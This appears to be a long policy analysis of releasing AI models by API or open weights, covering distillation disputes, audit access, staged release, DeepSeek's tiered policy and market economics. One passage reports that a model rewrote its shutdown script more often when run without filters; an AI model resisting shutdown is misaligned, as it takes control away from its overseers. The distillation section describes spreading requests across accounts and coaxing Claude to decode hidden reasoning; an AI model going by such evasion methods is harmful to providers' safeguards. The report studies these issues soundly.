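The size of a model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal over a network. A file as large as Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but it would take about two weeks if the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second. This limit is practical because text answers are tiny compared with the weights. It would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so a developer also needs physical security and rules about who can access the files.

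### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training its own model on that model's answers. The answers are more useful if they include the model's reasoning, because the new model can then learn how to work through a problem.

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading laboratories distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models covertly, against its terms and through fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. By September it had named seven Chinese laboratories and given totals for five of them.

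| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

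Anthropic alleges that the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied on middlemen. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect customers' exchanges with them.

Shevlane had suggested limiting the number of requests per user to curb this kind of copying, but that fails when the copier spreads its requests across many accounts. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per account a day, which is less than many ordinary customers make. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

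Anthropic had also tried to protect Claude's reasoning by returning only a coded reference, which Claude could use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn the references back into the full reasoning.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models. The Chengdu footage and the Russian passwords reached Anthropic this way. If the allegation is true, these users were wrong about which model they were using and which company could read their data. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine does not face this risk.

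The US government has made similar accusations. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). They alleged that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their strategy (Caixin Global, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

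The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Ministry of Commerce has replied for the industry. In its first statement, it rejected the charge and described distillation as widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the German broadcaster DW. In September it called the American allegations groundless and a double standard, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

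The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic's account is detailed, but it comes from a competitor, and the public cannot check it because Anthropic holds the logs.

The public evidence is weaker for the narrower claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made that claim in July. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had sent the overwhelming majority of its requests to Opus, an older line of models. Fable 5 went on sale in June and was switched off from 12 June until 1 July, so Moonshot could have used the public version for at most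 about four weeks before it launched K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to collect examples for the final stages of training, but K3's main training must have begun earlier. None of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model.

For a developer choosing between an API and open weights, distillation mainly means that an API protects a model's abilities for less time than it protects the weights. The safeguards don't carry over to a distilled copy. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous answers would not be enough to keep those abilities from spreading. This claim is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic's filters left Kimi K3 weak at hacking, and there is little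 public evidence for either.

Filters seem to make copying harder. Anthropic reports that Z.AI gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's stronger safeguards had moved the extraction attempts to less protected models that were still good enough.

### Who checks the provider

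Measures that make a model harder to copy may also make it harder for outsiders to scrutinise. For example, Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training but also gives less information to outside researchers who want to know whether the model recognises tests or plans to deceive.

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the original argument for deeper scrutiny in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, so the auditor can fine-tune the model, mount stronger attacks on it and study how it reaches an answer. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test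 results.

An auditor can do much of this without a copy of the weights. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could also work through a special interface after promising not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The table compares what an auditor can establish with such supervised access, an ordinary API account and a copy of the weights.

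| What an auditor wants to know | Ordinary API | Supervised deeper access | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hosted service block harmful requests? | Yes | Yes | No, since the filters are elsewhere |
| What can the model do without filters? | Only by getting round them | Yes, if the provider turns them off | Yes |
| Can fine-tuning bring out hidden abilities? | Only within a fine-tuning service | If the terms allow it | Yes |
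| What happens inside the model? | Very little | As far as the permitted tools reach | As far as current methods reach |
| What did the developer train it on? | No | If the developer opens its records | No, unless the data are public |
| Can another team repeat the test later? | Only while the provider keeps that version | With the provider's consent | Yes |

An auditor of an API provider needs the provider's records as much as access to the model. Even a copy of the weights would not show who misused the hosted service, how many honest users the filters blocked or what the developer found in its own tests.

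In practice, an evaluator's access depends a good deal on who they are. The government institutes that assessed Kimi K3 could test the leading US models with their safeguards off. Concordia AI used black-box API access, though it could compare results with and without guardrails. A university researcher may have only a customer's account, which the provider may close if it mistakes attempts to break the safeguards for a real attack.

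*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended standard procedures for giving academics access to industry models, but warned that such programmes could entrench existing inequalities between institutions. Providing this access securely also remains an unsolved problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research topic.

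An evaluator needs independence as well as access. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia's evaluation. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms, and the unflattering shutdown result suggests that they worked. Still, an evaluator that hopes for more commissions has some reason to be lenient.

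Evaluators who choose their own tests can find what a developer's report leaves out. DeepSeek's technical report described DeepSeek V4 Pro as competitive with leading US models. CAISI, which committed to a set of benchmarks before testing the model, found that it did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including private tests of reasoning and software engineering. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, but the weights are public, so anyone, including DeepSeek, can test the same model and challenge the result.

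Outsiders have to trust that the provider of a hosted model gives auditors and customers the same system. The alleged substitution of Claude for Kimi is an extreme example of how that trust can fail. Ordinary changes matter too, since a provider can loosen a filter the day after an audit. Auditors therefore need to record the model version and filter settings, and someone has to repeat the audit when either changes.

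Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies and gave two replies. First, open release does not create collective control either, because it lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Second, wide availability may mainly help those who already have power. For example, an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. These are fair points against assuming that open weights spread power evenly, but they do not make a provider's decisions more accountable. Shevlane accepted this and proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access, perhaps through a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities.

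A developer can make itself more accountable without waiting for such a platform. Before launch, it can give an outside auditor a contractual right to test the model with and without filters, inspect samples of suspensions and refusals, and publish the results without the developer's approval. Protecting customers' privacy in those samples would limit how much detail the auditor could publish. DeepSeek's December policy provides some accountability by separating the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not committed to publishing its full safety analyses for its most capable models, so outsiders would still have to trust its account of how large the margin of safety is.

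## Combining the two: vetted access, staged release and conditional opening

A developer can also combine API access with open weights. It can limit its strongest model to a few vetted users, share the weights with approved parties, start with an API and publish the weights later, or publish a small model and keep the large one closed.

| Design | Who decides | What they check | What can leak | What triggers the next step |
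|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to a stronger model | The developer | Users' identity, employer and purpose | Account keys, the model's answers, lists of unrepaired flaws | Better safeguards, or enough time for defenders to prepare |
| Gated download | The developer, sometimes with a hosting platform | The same, plus a signed contract | The weights | Often nothing planned |
| API first, weights later | The developer | Test results and what users try to do | The model's answers, until the developer publishes the weights | Finished tests, a date or a rival's release |
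| Small open model beside a closed leader | The developer | The small model with its safeguards removed | Abilities the small model learned from the large one | A new leading model, which makes the old one less worth protecting |

### Vetted access to a stronger model

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave a small group of trusted organisations early access through its Glasswing programme so that they could prepare their defences.

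*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 essay from the American developer Thinking Machines Lab, compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair. The comparison works for existing flaws but less well over time, because programmers keep writing code with new ones. Early access lets defenders clear a backlog, but afterwards they still need a model about as good as the attackers have.

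The head start that vetted partners get can be short. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners in June 2026. By early November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. The partners' head start was therefore about five months, and for nearly three weeks of that time the US directive cut off everyone's access, including theirs.

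OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets individual security professionals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of a whole team. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less security work, for users who pass further checks. Such programmes suit security consultants whose legitimate test attacks would be blocked by an ordinary filter. OpenAI can't confirm through identity checks that a consultant's client has agreed to a test, but it knows whom to pursue if the client hasn't.

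Choosing who gets access to a model also determines whose software gets protected first. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Billions of people use these companies' products, which is a good reason to choose them. But Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, and outsiders would need to know which candidates were rejected to judge whether commercial ties influenced the selection.

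Vetting would favour large, known institutions even if nobody intended it. Suppose checking an applicant takes 16 hours of staff time, whatever the applicant's size. Checking a bank with 1,000 security engineers then takes about one minute per engineer, while checking a volunteer who maintains software alone takes 16 hours for one person. The developer will tend to check the bank first, even if thousands of companies depend on the volunteer's code. Applicants with an established employer are also easier to verify, which puts freelancers and researchers in poorer countries at a disadvantage.

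A developer can reduce this bias by publishing its criteria, reserving places for small maintainers and letting rejected applicants appeal. It could also let a trusted body, such as a software foundation, vouch for people that body already knows. This would save staff time, but some of the favouritism would then come from the foundation.

### Gated download and the LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence, deciding applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not retrieve those already downloaded. In July it released the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

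Meta had checked who the applicants were, but this gave little protection once one copy had leaked, because the file works equally well for people who never applied. Stricter vetting would also cover how recipients store the weights and who can access the machines that hold them. Giving each recipient a slightly different, marked copy would not undo a leak, but it might reveal the source and so deter some people.

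Tse and colleagues describe a technical remedy that would encrypt the weights so that nobody could run or change the model without authorised decryption. Nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model. If it worked, the developer could switch off a customer's copy by refusing to decrypt it, which would make the download more like API access. A hospital that wanted the weights so that it wouldn't depend on its supplier would lose much of that independence.

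CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might one day limit downloads of some weights to verified users and approved uses. This could be worthwhile if the developer would prefer to delay a model's general release but could accept it. It is a poor choice if general release would be intolerable, because one leak has the same result as publishing the weights.

### API first, weights later: from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

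OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million weights, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile it gave research partners early access and looked for signs of misuse, and by November it had found no strong evidence of any. Two other researchers had published their own reconstruction of the largest version in August, which left OpenAI with much less to gain by withholding the original.

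OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by size, making a larger model public at each step. Experience with a small model is weak evidence about a larger one, which may have capabilities the small one lacks. By 2026, developers more often opened access to a single model in stages, so the evidence from early users was about the same weights that the public would later receive.

Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, citing dual-use risks (the same skills serve defence and attack). It then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

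The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together with Z.AI, they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, including more than 1,000 of medium to high risk. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Such a service can benefit defenders before they have the model's weights.

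It is less clear how exclusive the early stage was. That article, from 18 August, describes a limited release to trusted partners, but three days earlier ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that the model was available through Z.AI's coding subscription. If any subscriber could use it, the vetted partners had little or no head start after the announcement, and the delay restricted access only to the weights.

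ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.AI had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring would not come with the weights, but until the release Z.AI could use them to learn what people tried to do with the model.

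Z.AI made publication conditional on completing its own work. A condition tied to the defenders' progress would have been more demanding. For instance, Z.AI could have waited until the software makers had repaired a stated share of the 1,000 more serious flaws. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, but Z.AI helped write their framework, so it is partly assessing itself.

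Releasing a model through an API first doesn't achieve much unless the developer might still decide not to release the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the API opened, which was long enough to discover an obvious fault but hardly long enough to study misuse, repeat the tests and change course. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever the release mode changes, which includes moving from an API to open weights even though the model is the same.

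### Thinking Machines' path

Thinking Machines supports open weights because it thinks the people who use a model in their work know best what it should do, and it does not want expertise concentrated in a few laboratories. It also thinks indiscriminate release is unsafe. Its rule is to choose, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports.

The essay gives each stage a purpose. Defenders get early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to build their own tools. One precedent is the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals. The public gets monitored access, so that the developer can see what people attempt before removing the controls. The company may then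 publish the weights, but it does not treat this step as automatic.

Fine-tuning on the provider's computers is the most distinctive of these stages. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it allows more misuse than an ordinary API. The company also has a commercial interest in this stage, since it sells the service as Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus.

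Thinking Machines followed a shorter process with its own models. It published Inkling's weights at launch in mid-July but only previewed the lighter Inkling-Small, planning to release its weights after testing. By the end of the month it described both as open-weight. It based its case for publishing on internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. None of these showed a material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

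In its essay, Thinking Machines leaves the hardest questions open: what evidence should justify the next stage, what should pause it, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It also recognizes that the stages must move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Open models are only about half a year behind in hacking, so a developer that spends a year on the stages may find that someone else has already published an equivalent model.

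### Small open models beside a closed leader

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping its best model closed and releasing the weights of a less capable one, as OpenAI and Google do. Outsiders can then inspect and adapt the open model, while the developer keeps control of its most valuable product. Some adaptations are defensive. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of classifiers that check content against a written safety policy.

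Releasing a small model's weights while restricting access to a larger model works as a safety measure only if the small model is much less dangerous, which its size doesn't guarantee. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3, yet it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while British and American evaluators measured 32% for Kimi K3. The scores come from different testers, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The developer also has to test for abilities that the small model may have picked up if it was trained on the large model's answers.

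Customers who need the best model still depend on the API. The developer may release the weights of its previous best model once it has a better one, as xAI did. But a commercially outdated model may still be dangerous, for example if it is better at hacking than any model criminals can already download.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires a formal decision for each model on whether to offer it through an API or release its weights. Releasing the weights requires separate approval, based on tests of the model without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers.

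DeepSeek's staff first test the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, they must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the chosen release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive but isn't inclined to from one that does deceive (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction provides limited assurance for open weights, because someone who has the weights can train an adapter that makes the model inclined to deceive.

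The staff then place the model in a tier by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. They do this separately for each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model with a modest overall ranking can still be placed in the top tier for biology.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
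|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a written internal record of that margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

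A red line is an outcome DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. The red-line analysis assesses how close the model would bring the world to such an outcome with all safeguards in place. At L2, DeepSeek's staff must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release, but they need only consider a staged release and can presumably decide against one.

They also have to record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much risk the release would add, both on its own and to the accumulated total. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

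If DeepSeek does publish, it must confirm in the documentation that the assessment took place, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. It will then follow public reports about the model and receive complaints through a contact address. 程 adds that the licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the four kinds of harm. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's practice of publishing mainly under the MIT licence, which permits any use. The terms can bind customers of the hosted service, but they will do little to restrict the use of downloaded copies unless DeepSeek changes the licence.

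DeepSeek accepts this extra work rather than close its models because, it argues, open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders verify how a model behaves, and let organisations keep their data on their own premises. Defenders can also adapt an open model, and so rely less on a handful of closed providers. Foreign users could still lose out under the policy. ChinaTechNews points out that they may get DeepSeek's most capable models only through its API, which would not suit a company that refuses to send its data abroad.

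### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 starts from how much risk society can bear. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh where people will deploy the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand and recover from the harm. The risk is too high when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues ask developers to make an overall judgement.

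In the *green zone*, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or retrains it for harm, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the *yellow zone*, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, vetted access for researchers, or an API while the developer evaluates the weights. In the *red zone*, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to be in the red zone, hosting platforms, defenders and others have to limit the damage.

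The zones do not correspond neatly to DeepSeek's tiers. An L3 model can be fit to publish if it is far enough from every red line, and an L1 model can be too dangerous to publish if the strongest existing open model is too dangerous. Tse and colleagues compare models with their rivals mainly to decide how much testing and outside auditing a release needs, whereas DeepSeek uses the comparison to decide whether its committee has to approve the weights.

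The framework also leaves loss of control out of the risks it examines, because its contributors saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. Concordia AI's own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that same month suggests otherwise. The model rewrote its shutdown script far more often when run without filters, as a downloaded copy would be. This single laboratory result supports DeepSeek's decision to test for loss of control, though it doesn't prove that open release raises the danger in ordinary use.

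### A standard that moves with the competition

A model's tier under DeepSeek's system can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 for hacking ability, the strongest closed model scores 80 and DeepSeek has a model that scores 60 (all invented numbers). DeepSeek's model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival releases an open model that scores 65 the next day, DeepSeek's model becomes L1. If the true red line is 55, DeepSeek's model is too dangerous to publish on both days, but its tier guarantees a red-line analysis only on the first.

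If DeepSeek takes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its open reference for hacking, a new model that is slightly less capable would be L1, even though the reference is already comparable to Mythos 5. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers that depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. Relative tiers reintroduce precedent, because the least cautious developer sets the baseline for everyone else.

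DeepSeek partly guards against this by requiring its staff to record the accumulated risk as well as what the new release adds, and by refusing to publish any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. This protection depends on how seriously they take those duties for an L1 model, when the tier implies that there is little to worry about. A red-line analysis for every model near the top of L1 would fix most of this weakness with modest effort.

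The choice of test can also change a model's tier. On CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5, which would put GLM-5.3 in L3 by DeepSeek's definition. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well above Kimi K3 but well below the leading American models' average of 76%, which would put it in L2. A developer that wants to publish could choose the test that favors release, so it should name its tests before it sees the results.

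The comparison is stricter than it looks because DeepSeek tests its own model without filters but can test rivals' closed models only as a customer, with their filters switched on. The rivals will appear weaker than they are, so DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner.

### Committees that judge their own company

DeepSeek has no fixed numerical limits, so much depends on the people applying the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

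This mix helps because engineers know what the tests measured and managers can enforce a refusal. But the committee that makes the decision includes the model and product teams, even though DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. Their colleagues' work and the company's revenue may both depend on the decision. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests, especially in such a competitive industry.

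The written record of the safety margin at L3 is useful because somebody has to state how large the remaining margin is and on what evidence. However, 程 notes that nobody has settled how to quantify it. DeepSeek could let outsiders check the record by showing it to an evaluator such as Concordia AI before the upload and letting the evaluator publish its opinion, without any details that would help an attacker. It could also give outside members a vote on L3 releases, so that its staff could not approve one alone.

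## Competition, prices and dependence on a provider

DeepSeek's committee can decide that a model is safe enough to publish, but the company also has to decide whether it can afford to give the model away. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and compete with its developer on price, and customers can switch hosts. Many customers want open weights for these reasons.

### Prices and market shares

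Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but an open-weight model lets other companies enter the market by hosting it, and small software firms by adapting it to one trade. If several hosts offer the same model, the price should fall towards the cost of running it.

Open models are much cheaper than closed ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens between May and September 2025, eight times the $0.23 charged for open ones. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still growing. The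 23% leaves out other companies' closed models, so the real shift away from closed models may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

Large companies seem to have moved much less. Three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' API use, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI developer Reflection and argues for open models. That figure excludes companies that run open models on their own machines. OpenRouter looks so different, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), because its buyers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch and do not include large enterprises with negotiated contracts. *State of AI* (2026) found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand and closed providers could still charge more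 for work where mistakes are expensive.

An open model can also lower the price of a closed one even if no customers switch, because customers can credibly threaten to leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose API cost about a twentieth as much as OpenAI's API for GPT-4o. Industry reports describe Chinese API prices as "anchored by DeepSeek" since early 2025, even for customers who never switched. Market shares therefore understate how much open weights affect prices.

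Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no steady decline. Du also found that market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal competitors to five. Better chips and software also reduce prices, so open weights are not the only cause of the price decline.

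### What a hold-up costs

Falling prices help a customer less if it cannot easily switch providers. Suppose an insurer has built its claims system on one provider's API, and switching would cost $800,000 in new software and testing. At renewal, the provider could charge up to $800,000 more than a competitor before switching became cheaper.

The insurer could instead build on an open model that several hosts offer. This would cut its switching cost to $0.1 million but add $0.3 million a year in operating costs. A provider that used its full bargaining power could then extract $0.7 million less. If *p* is the yearly chance that a provider uses its full bargaining power, the open model saves money on average when 0.7*p* is greater than 0.3, or when *p* is above about 43%.

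This assumes that both models do the job equally well, that the provider makes at most one such demand a year, and that it takes everything it can. The result changes a lot with the assumptions, as these invented variations show.

| Assumption | Yearly chance above which portability pays |
|---|---|
| Base case | 43% |
| The provider takes half of what it could | 86% |
| The provider takes 40% of what it could | Never |
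| Portability costs only $0.1 million a year extra | 14% |
| Portability also prevents a $1 million interruption | 18% |

A provider that wants to keep its reputation will rarely exploit a customer as much as it could, so many companies are probably right to stay with an ordinary API. But a provider is less likely to exploit a customer that can easily leave, so an insurer that pays for the ability to switch may benefit even if it never uses it.

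The insurer could get some protection for less than $0.3 million a year by negotiating a price cap and a long notice period, or by regularly testing its system on a second provider's model. A tested alternative would have helped when the US government's directive took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but a price cap would not have.

Open weights also don't make switching free. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open models in late 2025 and found that the service can differ between hosts even when the model is the same. Customers also kept using older versions after newer ones came out, as one would expect if switching takes work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* adds that providers can keep customers through interfaces and stored memory, so leaving can get harder even as tokens get cheaper. The $0.1 million estimate would hold only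 if the insurer kept its records, instructions and tests outside any one host's system.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense came to regard a provider's continuing control as a security risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

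*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Armed forces have reason to worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a tool they rely on. There is also a democratic argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide what the military may do within the law.

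On the other hand, a supplier that states its limits openly is not sabotaging anyone. A customer that dislikes those limits can buy elsewhere, but the designation went further than that. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, but it doesn't show that every hosted model is too risky for a government to use.

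The insurer's calculation helps explain why a military might want its own copy of a model. If losing access at the wrong moment would cost $100 million instead of $1 million, portability pays once the yearly chance of such a loss exceeds about 0.3%. With the weights on its own machines, the Pentagon would not have to fear that Anthropic would tighten a filter or close the Pentagon's account. The developer's training choices would still affect how the model behaved, though the Pentagon could try to change that by fine-tuning. A company that thinks some military uses are wrong would lose its practical means of preventing them.

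### Why a company would give away a costly model

A developer has already spent the training money by the time it decides how to release a model, so the decision depends on the future profit from each option. Suppose exclusive access would earn it $150 million, and publishing the weights would cut this to $60 million because other hosts would charge less. Publishing is worthwhile if it brings in more than $90 million some other way. Training costs still matter for future models, since a developer that never recovers them will eventually stop training new ones.

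The other income often comes from products that customers buy to use alongside the model. Xu and colleagues point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. IBM does the same with its Granite models. A company that sells little besides its models has less to gain this way, which may be why Moonshot's licence requires some companies that host Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement.

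Wide adoption can also bring later sales. When programmers build tools around one family of models, its next version becomes easier to sell, and the family may become a standard. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add a national reason: open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their chips for. A developer that is behind may also publish its model to put pressure on the leaders. It gives up little, because few customers would pay much for its model, while the leaders could lose the high prices they charge.

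These interests affect the public debate too. In July 2026, technology companies argued in a joint letter, published by Microsoft (2026), that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it can profit from models that other companies give away. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, but its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good in *Our position on open-weights models*. He also denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban to protect its business.

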